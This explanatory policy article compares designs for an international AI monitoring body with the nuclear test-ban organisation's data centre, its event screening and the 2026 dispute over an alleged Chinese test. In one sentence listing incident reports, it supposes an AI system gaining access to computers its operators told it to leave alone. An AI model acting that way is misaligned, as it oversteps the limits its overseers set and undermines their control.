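# Should an international AI monitoring body only distribute data, or also assess risk?

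## What would it mean for an AI monitoring body to pass on data without judging it?

An international AI monitoring body would be a permanent organisation, created by agreement between states, that gathers information about the most powerful AI systems and shares it with its members. No such body exists as of December 2026. In September, twenty-two political leaders asked UN member states to explore creating an institution with some of these tasks. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. Both appeals leave open whether such an institution should only pass on information or also tell governments what it means.

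Suppose a member state notifies the body that a company has kept 50,000 AI chips working on one job for ninety days. The body's secretariat, its permanent international staff, could forward the notification to every government without comment. Or it could add that the job looks like the training of a very powerful model, that the model is probably dangerous in certain hands, and perhaps that the company broke a rule by starting. Forwarding the notification without comment keeps the secretariat out of the argument about how dangerous AI is, but a government with no AI specialists may not be able to do anything with raw figures on chip use. An interpretation would give that government something to act on, but it would also commit the secretariat to claims that the company, its home state and many scientists may reject.

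The nuclear test-ban organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors and sends governments what the sensors record, but leaves it to them to decide whether a nuclear explosion took place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, inspects nuclear sites and draws conclusions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the agency inspected Iran's secret nuclear programme after whistleblowers exposed it, found Iran in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reported the violation to the UN Security Council.

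### Five steps from data to judgement

Several kinds of statement lie between data, such as an instrument reading, and judgement, such as an accusation against a government. It helps to distinguish five.

| Step | What the body hands over | AI example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Readings or records as received, before any analysis by the body | A company's log of which chips it ran and for how long | The trace of ground motion from one seismic station |
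| Processed product | Data the body has combined, estimated or tabulated by a fixed method, with stated uncertainty | An estimate that the job took between 1.2 and 1.9 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | The time, place, depth and magnitude of an event, with error margins, from many stations |
| Characterisation | A statement of what kind of event or system the data are consistent with | The pattern of chip use fits the training of one large model | The signals fit an underground explosion better than an earthquake |
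| Risk assessment | A judgement of how likely and how serious the harm is | The model would probably help an unskilled attacker to shut down a power grid | A state with this much enriched uranium could probably build a weapon within a year |
| Compliance finding | A statement that a state or company has or has not kept to an agreed rule | The company failed to notify a training run that it had to notify | The IAEA's finding against Iran |

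The estimate in the table is simple arithmetic on the invented case. Suppose each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and long jobs reach between 30 and 50 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed they reach and by the time gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Anyone using the same inputs and method gets the same range, so a secretariat can publish it without much fear of argument, although somebody still had to choose the 30 and 50 per cent figures.

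Characterisation also requires knowledge of what known cases look like. A company that keeps 50,000 chips busy for ninety days might be training one model, training several, or using an existing model to answer customers' requests. The total number of operations does not distinguish between these possibilities. An analyst would want to know how the chips exchanged data and whether the power draw rose and fell, and would then have to say which explanation fits best.

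To assess risk, an analyst also has to consider who might get hold of the model, what safeguards the company has put around it, and how bad the result would be if those safeguards failed. The chip log doesn't contain this information, so two competent analysts with identical logs can disagree about the risk without either having made a mistake.

A compliance finding is a separate judgment from a risk assessment, rather than a step beyond it. A company can break a notification rule while training a harmless model, or build a dangerous model without breaking any rule. A compliance finding also requires a rule, and no worldwide rule on training runs exists. A new body could therefore assess risk immediately, but it could issue compliance findings only after its members had agreed on obligations.

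If the secretariat distributes only processed data, intelligence services, ministries, companies and newspapers will characterise and assess it themselves, each from its own point of view. A rule that the body must not judge therefore leaves the judging to them, and in practice favours those that have analysts.

### What there would be to monitor

Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what existing systems can do. That limit moves with every release, which makes the term awkward for lawmakers. Some of them instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because regulators can count it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The invented job above would use at least twelve times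 that many.

A monitoring body could draw on five main kinds of information. It could track the specialised chips that developers need for training, through sales records, declarations or inspections. Wasil reports that some proposals would have an international agency check that advanced chips are used for safe purposes, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. The body could also monitor data centres' electricity use through grid meters or satellite images of their cooling equipment. It could ask developers to declare training runs above a certain size. Finally, it could collect test results for finished models and reports of incidents, such as an AI system gaining access to computers its operators had told it to leave alone.

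A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. For example, evaluators might give a model software with a known flaw and count how often it breaks in. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and tuning. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

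This matters for the meaning of "raw". An electricity reading, like a seismogram, comes from an instrument and can be checked with another. Test scores and incident reports depend on people's choices about which tasks to use, when to stop trying, and whether an odd event is serious enough to report. These scores and reports still count as raw data under the table's definition because the secretariat has not analysed them, even though the developer has. A secretariat that forwards a company's score untouched therefore passes on the company's judgement without adding its own. The test-ban organisation has much less of this problem because its main data come from instruments it oversees.

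### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017. Shortly before that week, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of those two weaknesses, a monitoring body could address the lack of verification.

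The most specific request for an institution came on 21 September, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories came from twenty countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A body can enable verification by distributing data, but before it can convene states, someone has to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is an amount of training compute, a processed product is enough. But the signatories referred to capability thresholds, and establishing that a model has crossed one requires interpreting test results, and so at least a characterisation.

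Seven weeks later a smaller group took an approach closer to simply sharing data. Nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration does not create a body to draw conclusions from the repository. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. By late November President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among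 the declaration's supporters, according to allAfrica (2026).

Guterres spoke on 23 November in Bridgetown, at a special summit on AI safety hosted by the UN and Barbados. He asked member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). In allAfrica's account of his remarks to reporters, he asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, so the one-year target seems to be a hope rather than a negotiating timetable.

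The framework Guterres wanted involves both sharing data and judging it. According to allAfrica, it includes common safety measures, standards and ways of testing, a minimum of transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply all this alone. A body that only forwards records could meet a transparency requirement but not one for independent evaluation, because an evaluator who tests a model produces findings about it. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

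Guterres returned to the theme at the Security Council the next day, calling for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and saying that the UN's new scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Countries with the same evidence are not equally able to use it, as the hosts in Bridgetown seemed to recognize. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a country unable to understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said it should. A small state with that power would still need someone to advise it on when to use it.

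The large gap is the United States and China, whose leaders did not sign the September call and are not on the original Paris list. An AFP story in The Express Tribune described international regulation as little more than a pipe dream while the two countries compete for the lead. It also noted that President Trump had hosted technology executives in September who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while those of Nvidia and Meta oppose one. Still, three large American companies signed in Paris although their government did not, which suggests that a monitoring body might get some of the data it wants from firms before it gets it from states.

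Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and as of 24 November the UN had not chosen his successor. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice critical to whether the UN's recent work on AI continues. One candidate, the Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, wants states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), though she did not propose an agency to do it.

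Wasil names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who have looked to the IAEA as a model. He says an "IAEA for AI" would generally set safety standards, monitor whether developers keep to them, and see that countries share the benefits. He is cautious about the comparison because states founded the IAEA after the bombs of the Second World War had made the danger plain, whereas experts still argue about whether, when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart to the agency is unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. That objection bears on any monitoring body, including one that only distributes data, since any such body would need to know where the chips and models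 are.

### Four designs

A data-only body would follow the model of the test-ban organisation. It would collect data, process them by published methods and distribute them equally to every member, leaving governments to characterise what the data show and take any further steps. The appeal is that states that distrust one another may still accept a common set of numbers, provided they can check how the secretariat produced them.

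A body with full powers of assessment would, like the IAEA, tell its members what it believes a system can do, how dangerous it is and, once rules exist, who has broken them. This would help governments that cannot do the analysis themselves, but member states might try to influence the body's findings or dismiss them as politically biased.

Some designs have one institution collect the data and another, perhaps a panel of scientists, interpret it. The collector would then be less likely to lose access to data centres and company records in a dispute over the panel's conclusions.

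A secretariat could also interpret the data without giving an opinion on whether anyone should be alarmed or was at fault. For example, it might announce that a training run had passed an agreed threshold, or publish competing explanations of test results with its confidence in each.

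## How does the nuclear test-ban organisation share data without giving a verdict?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion, but its staff analyse the data from their instruments as well as distributing it. They work out where and when each event happened and how large it was, and mark about a third of all events as consistent with natural or non-nuclear causes.

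The treaty is not in force, because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission has built the monitoring system, as *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) explains, and already sends data to the states that have signed.

### From a monitoring station to a government

On 25 May 2009, at 00:54 Universal Time, North Korea carried out its second announced nuclear test. The shock waves reached stations of the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of more than 300 facilities that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactivity. States own and run the stations on their territory, but under the authority of the organisation's secretariat in Vienna. The network uses satellite time stamps and digital signatures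 so that recipients can check that nobody has tampered with the data.

The recordings go to the International Data Centre (IDC), an office within the secretariat. Computers there search each station's record for signals and group signals from different stations that belong to the same event. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the IDC sends member states automatic event lists one, four and six hours after an event, each using more stations than the last. Analysts then check and correct the automatic results and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days. Koch reports in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* that the bulletin for that event used 72 signal arrivals from 59 stations.

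Ground vibrations can point to an explosion but can't reliably show that it was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gases can provide evidence of that, though the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station. A reviewed radioactivity report is ready about three days after a station collects its sample. Since a sample doesn't show where the material came from, analysts use weather data to trace the air back to places it may have passed over.

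Some selection happens before the bulletin goes out. In 2024 analysts located 47,553 events, but only 34,849 entered the official bulletin, according to *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products* (2025). The rest did not meet the fixed criteria for what counts as an event.

A state usually receives the data through its National Data Centre (NDC), the institution it names to obtain and analyse the data for its government. Many NDCs are earthquake institutes or radiation agencies. The organisation in Vienna offers them training and a software package called "NDC in a box", because not every member has the people or equipment to set up a centre alone. An NDC can repeat the analysis and come to a different result. Koch, at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, did this for the 2009 test with the German centre's sponsorship. Koch downloaded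 the IDC's recordings, found that one station's estimate rested on a spurious signal, and added seven IMS stations that the bulletin had not used for that measurement. *Systematic Seismic Events Discrimination Methods at the Kenya National Data Centre (N090)* (Mulwa, 2024) describes how that centre sorts events by its own methods. Governments can combine such work with intelligence and diplomacy before deciding whether to announce what they think happened.

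### What the Protocol lets the data centre do

The U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* reproduces the treaty's Protocol, which sets out the duties of the International Data Centre (IDC) in Part I, paragraphs 16 to 23. Under paragraph 16, the IDC receives, processes, analyses, reports on and archives the data. Under paragraph 17, its procedures and screening criteria go into an operational manual, so its staff cannot invent a new test for a particular event. Member states approve the first version of the manual, and their Executive Council approves later changes.

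Paragraph 18 lists the standard products, which all members receive free. They include lists of detected signals, event bulletins with values and uncertainties, bulletins from which the IDC has screened out some events, and summaries. Under the same paragraph, these products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements remain the states' responsibility. Paragraph 20 gives members open, equal and timely access to all the data, raw or processed, so a government that suspects the IDC of a mistake can check the recordings.

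A state can also ask the IDC for more than the standard products, and the Protocol then specifies whose product most of the results are:

| Paragraph | What a state may request | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | A special expert study to improve estimates such as an event's depth or size | The Protocol does not assign it to the requesting state |
| 20(c) | Expert help in identifying the source of a specific event, using IMS data and the state's own | The requesting state's product, but available to all |
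| 21 | Routine screening by criteria that the state has set | The requesting state's product |
| 22(b) | Installation of the state's own software at the IDC | The requesting state's product |

Paragraph 20(c) goes furthest because it lets an IDC expert help a government work out whether an event was a mine blast or a bomb, not only how large it was. The answer belongs to the government that asked, so the secretariat avoids taking a position. Other members can also read the answer, so the help doesn't give that government a private advantage.

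This arrangement is partly a fiction, since the same expert could be using the same data and methods for a standard bulletin. But it means that a government has to put its name to the question, and nobody can cite the answer as the finding of an international body. An AI secretariat could analyse a training run on the same terms.

The last paragraph, 23, requires the IDC to monitor and report how well the stations, communication links and its own computers are working. Without that information, a government could not tell a quiet region from one where the instruments had failed.

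### How the data centre screens out earthquakes

Event screening uses agreed numerical criteria to filter out events that look natural or non-nuclear. Paragraph 18(b) requires the bulletin to give a number for how far each event meets the criteria. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a 2025 presentation by IDC staff Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, explains how the scores work. One is for depth, because many earthquakes occur deeper than anyone can bury a bomb. Another uses underwater sound, and a third compares two measures of the event's size. A positive result on any one of the three is enough to screen an event out.

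The comparison of sizes depends on two kinds of wave. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, and seismologists use them to calculate a magnitude called mb. Surface waves travel along the outside and give a magnitude called Ms. For the same mb, earthquakes tend to have a larger Ms than underground explosions do. In 2009 the IDC considered events with an mb of at least 3.5 and drew its line at:

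Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

The IDC screened out an event if its Ms lay above the line by more than the margin of error. Take an invented earthquake with an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 4.3. The line for that mb is at 1.25 × 4.5 − 2.2 = 3.425. The earthquake is 0.875 above it, and the IDC would screen it out. An invented explosion with the same mb but an Ms of 3.0 is 0.425 below the line and stays in the bulletin. North Korea's test of 2009 is a much harder case:

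| Event | mb | Ms | Distance from the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented earthquake | 4.5 | 4.3 | +0.875 | Screened out |
| Invented explosion | 4.5 | 3.0 | −0.425 | Not screened out |
| North Korea 2009, IDC figures | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.175 | Not screened out, because of the error margin |
| North Korea 2009, Koch's figure for Ms | 4.5 | 3.74 | +0.315 | Probably screened out |

By the IDC's own figures, the test fell on the earthquake side of the line, and only the allowance for error kept it in the screened bulletin. With Koch's more careful measurement, the standard procedure would probably have filtered out a nuclear test that the government that conducted it had announced.

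The North Korean results led to a review of the line, but it is less clear that they caused the IDC to redraw it. Koch (2010) described the rule as the one then in use and reported that work on revisiting the criteria had begun. One proposal was to use a slope of 1 instead of 1.25, but Koch does not record a replacement formula. In *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015), Selby, a seismologist at Britain's AWE Blacknest, still listed the comparison among four "experimental provisional" criteria. He added that all three North Korean tests up to then had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb, and that scientists did not fully understand the physical basis of the comparison. The comparison remained among the IDC's scores in 2025, but its formula may have changed since 2009.

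States have accepted many unexplained earthquakes in the bulletin to reduce the chance of losing an explosion from it. The IDC also computes a fourth score, from waves recorded at regional distances, but does not use it for screening. The commission's working group on verification decided against using this score because it made the filter more likely to remove an explosion by mistake. That decision rested on a judgement about which error matters more, which cannot be settled with seismic data.

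Villagrán and colleagues estimate that the IDC usually screens out about 32 per cent of events, doesn't consider 35 per cent because they are too small, has insufficient data for 19 per cent, and tests but does not screen out the remaining 14 per cent. Everything except the first group stays in the screened bulletin. In 2024 the 14 per cent came to roughly 5,000 events. "Not screened out" means that none of the tests the IDC could apply gave enough reason to set the event aside, so it is not an accusation.

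Of the five steps between data and judgement, the IDC therefore goes as far as characterisation. It routinely tells governments when an event looks like an earthquake, but has no label for one that looks like a bomb. Few recipients seem to want even this information. In 2025, the IDC had 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin and only 15 to the screened one.

The organisation can say more in special analyses than in its routine bulletins. After North Korea's 2016 test, it gave members a technical analysis confirming that the explosion was certainly man-made, according to NK News' *Updated analysis says N. Korean test 4.85 on Richter scale*. The analysis also placed the explosion within 670 metres of the previous test. This was a strong finding, but a man-made explosion is not necessarily nuclear, and calling it nuclear would still not be a finding that a state broke a rule. It was also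 an easy case, since North Korea wanted the world to know about its test.

Screening also needs a large stock of known cases. Before the IDC in Vienna took over, staff at an American prototype tested the criteria on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, according to *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*. To screen out harmless AI training runs, a secretariat would need a comparable record of runs with known results. It would also have to revise its criteria far more often, because AI models, unlike earthquakes, change from year to year.

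### Who decides whether a state has broken the treaty

Each government judges the evidence for itself, and under the treaty it may use "national technical means" (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) as well as the IMS. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) sets out a procedure called consultation and clarification for a government that suspects a test. The government can ask the other state directly, which has 48 hours to answer. It can ask the head of the secretariat for relevant information the secretariat holds. Or it can go through the Executive Council, a group of 51 member states, which passes on the question and returns the answer within 96 hours. A government that is still dissatisfied can request more clarification, and then a Council meeting.

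Chalmers and Wingo think states have paid too little attention to this procedure. They argue that a formal request makes the dispute very public, and that a government could misuse the procedure if states don't share an understanding of how to use it. They recommend building confidence informally beforehand, for example through voluntary visits to test sites.

Any member can also request an on-site inspection, but the secretariat cannot. The request may rest on IMS data, national technical means or both. The Council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection without voting. If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the original request. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, for 60 days at first and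 130 at most.

Even then, the inspectors report factual findings rather than a verdict, and they can attach their disagreements with one another. The Council reviews the report and considers whether any non-compliance has occurred. The Council or the full conference of members can take the matter to the United Nations.

None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, so no state could demand an inspection in the 2026 dispute over China. The lack of inspections matters most for small or ambiguous events. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that, to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network, a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. They also cite a British view that no remote method can establish unambiguously that an underground event was man-made and nuclear. If that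 is right, even a secretariat with full authority to judge could not settle some cases without evidence from the site.

The IAEA, by contrast, has its inspectors report non-compliance, but its safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons forbid it to pass the information it gathers to other governments, as Chalmers and Wingo point out. The CTBTO can share earthquake recordings with everyone because they contain few secrets, so sharing them does little harm. A company's records of its chips and model tests would contain many secrets, so an AI body might find it harder to share data as openly as the CTBTO does, even if it also gave no verdicts.

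### Why negotiators left the verdict to governments

Scientists had argued about how to monitor a test ban since the 1950s, and the arguments were never purely scientific. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a network that experts discussed in Geneva in 1958. They expected it to leave about a tenth of events of around five kilotons unidentified, and these would have to be inspected. The Soviet estimate was 20 such events a year, while the American estimate was 100.

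In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on the initiative of two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. Its task was to design an international system of stations, communication links and data centres for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. At first, analysts at each station read measurements off their seismograms by eye, and national centres shared the measurements with all participants by telex. The group held worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, the second with four experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, so both superpowers had one. The third trial, from 1995, replaced them with a single prototype in Arlington, which became the model for the data centre in Vienna.

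Scientists from more than twenty countries had thus spent two decades exchanging data before and during the treaty talks of 1994 to 1996, which helps to explain why the negotiations over data sharing went comparatively smoothly. According to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), the dispute over interpretation came late in 1995. The United States, the only country that had run a prototype, wanted the IDC only to produce and distribute a bulletin of detected events. Its delegates argued that anything more would usurp the states' responsibility for assessing compliance. The non-aligned countries of the Group of 21 wanted usable reports, with some analysis and at least a preliminary identification of events that were clearly natural. Few of them could process the volume of raw data, and they feared that the American plan would shut them out of decisions.

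Delegates also disagreed about cost. Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated talks on the IDC, presented three options in February 1996 and described the one closest to Washington's position as the cheapest for the new organisation. Other delegates replied that it would be the most expensive for countries that wanted to participate fully, because each would have to pay for its own analysis. Germany then became the first Western ally to oppose the United States publicly, arguing that the IDC's experts should do substantial filtering of the data for all countries.

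The United States accepted the compromise, known as "enhanced option 2", in May 1996. Under it, the IDC would screen events by international criteria, filter them again by any criteria a state requested, and give technical help. Paragraphs 18, 20, 21 and 22 of the Protocol set out these services.

Some Group of 21 states would have liked the International Data Centre (IDC) to say explicitly when a violation had occurred, but few delegations pushed for this. Most thought that assessing compliance required political judgement and so belonged to states. They disagreed about how much help poorer states should get before making that judgement. The negotiators settled this by bargaining over access and cost, and the theory that data can be neutral had little influence.

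The voting rule for inspections was a compromise between the United States and China. The United States wanted inspections to start quickly, before short-lived radioactive gases and aftershocks disappeared. China feared espionage and interference, objected to the use of American intelligence as evidence, and worried that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of the Council, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection, while China first asked for two thirds, or 34. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, called the issue "make or break" and then offered three fifths, after checking that Britain, France and Russia would agree. The Americans did not want China to follow India out of the treaty, so they accepted "at least 30 affirmative votes". This was the only substantive change to the chairman's final text.

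## What happened when the test-ban organisation was pressed for a verdict?

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, using data from the test-ban organisation's network, and journalists asked the organisation what it had seen. Its head, Robert Floyd, gave two answers in eleven days, and they were hard to reconcile.

### The accusation and the replies

On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden its seismic signal. He added that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty. Just before the accusation, DiNanno mentioned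 President Trump's announcement that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, so Chinese officials could describe the charge as a pretext.

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not address the charge directly that day, according to ThePrint, but the organisation in Vienna did. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) told the press that on 22 June 2020 the network had picked up nothing "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test. He said that later, more detailed analyses had not altered "that determination". On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, repeated this almost word for word. He said it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*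 (2026).

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details at a Washington think tank. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that Yeaw described a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, recorded by the International Monitoring System station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

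The same day, CTBTO (2026) published a new statement from Floyd. He gave coordinates for two very small seismic events that the network had detected 12 seconds apart at 9:18 Universal Time on 22 June 2020. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion. With this data alone, he said, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

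The recordings were more than five years old, so they had not changed between the two statements. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the events at first, and suggests that American officials and the secretariat may have been in contact. Another possibility is that journalists asked first about a date and later about a particular minute, since the 17 February statement begins with the exact time the Americans had given.

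Both men addressed the Geneva conference on 23 February. Yeaw now called the event a "probable explosion", as quoted in the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Floyd told delegates that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of everything it records (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

### What the recordings could show

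An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and tends to produce strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which tends to produce strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found that the event had strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves, as an explosion might. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence".

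The 2020 signal was tiny compared with those from known tests. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) lists magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for China's ten tests at Lop Nur from 1990 to 1996. Each whole unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger, so even the smallest of those tests produced waves about 140 times larger than the 2020 event.

NORSAR estimated the size at between 3 and 15 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi. That estimate holds only if the explosive was in close contact with the surrounding rock. DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device inside a large underground cavity. The cavity spreads the pressure over a wide area of wall, and less of the energy turns into seismic waves. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, found that decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70 at most, in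 a salt dome, and put the factor for other rock at 20 to 40. Multiplying the possible apparent yields by these factors gives the real yields that could lie behind the signal:

| Apparent yield | Real yield if the factor is 20 | If it is 40 | If it is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

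The same signal is therefore compatible with a 3-tonne explosion, a 1,050-tonne explosion or no explosion. Experts disagree about which column applies. Liang notes that China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe the site as well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, adds that long, tunnel-like cavities give a decoupling factor of only about 5 to 10, and that vaporised material might seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

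The 500-tonne threshold also applies only to explosions that are not decoupled. Two of the yields in the table's bottom row exceed it, but the network would have recorded a signal equivalent to only 15 tonnes. Kitov writes that the network's threshold is not low enough to catch weapon-sized explosions in cavities. Floyd gave the 500-tonne figure in both February statements without mentioning decoupling, although China was accused of decoupling its test.

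In August, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) published the most confident independent reading in favour of the American account. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) treats the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and puts the yield at 10 tonnes, or 200 to 400 tonnes if China decoupled the test. It argues that so large a yield points to a nuclear explosion because permitted experiments are less powerful. This is partly circular, since the large yield comes from assuming that there was a decoupled explosion. The reported coordinates also conflict with SWP's reading. Osugi puts the two events more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and by Floyd's figures they were about 60 kilometres apart, too far for one to be the collapse of a cavity left by the other. The locations could be wrong by that much because they rest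 on essentially one station, but Floyd published no margins of error. SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

More data might settle the question. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026) that seismologists in China surely have recordings from the country's large network, which is mostly closed to outsiders. US officials have not said whether they hold other evidence, such as intercepted conversations or radioactive traces. In September the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Inspectors could search the site, but only once the treaty is in force. In November about 250 experts from more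 than 60 countries were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia, Floyd told Kommersant.

A secretariat with authority to give verdicts would have had the same weak recordings. NORSAR was free to reach a conclusion and declined to, so in this case the shortage of data was a bigger obstacle than the organisation's limited mandate.

### Where each statement falls between data and judgement

The table sorts what Floyd told the press in February by the five steps from raw data to a compliance finding.

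| Date | What Floyd said | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | The network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and detected all six North Korean tests | None: it describes the network's performance |
| 6 February | It detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear weapon test explosion | Characterisation |
| 6 February | More detailed analyses have not altered "that determination" | Characterisation, in the language of a finding |
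| 6 February | Any nuclear test is of deepest concern, and the treaty should enter into force | None: it is a political position |
| 17 February | Two events occurred at 9:18, 12 seconds apart, at stated coordinates | Processed product, without the usual margins of error |
| 17 February | The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more | None: it describes the network's performance |
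| 17 February | The two events were far below that level | Processed product |
| 17 February | This data alone does not allow a confident assessment of the cause | Declines to characterise |
| Both | Tools for smaller explosions exist but need the treaty to be in force | None: it describes the law |

On 6 February Floyd spoke of "detecting" explosions above 500 tonnes, and on 17 February of "identifying" them. "Identifying" is the accurate word, because the network picked up two events far below 500 tonnes but can't identify events that small.

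Whether the two statements contradict each other depends on what "consistent with" means. If the 6 February statement meant that no event showed positive signs of a nuclear explosion, both can be true. But in ordinary scientific use, an event is consistent with an explosion unless something about it rules an explosion out. Floyd said on 17 February that the data could not establish the cause, so the data had not ruled out an explosion. On that reading the 6 February statement was wrong, and most readers probably took it that way.

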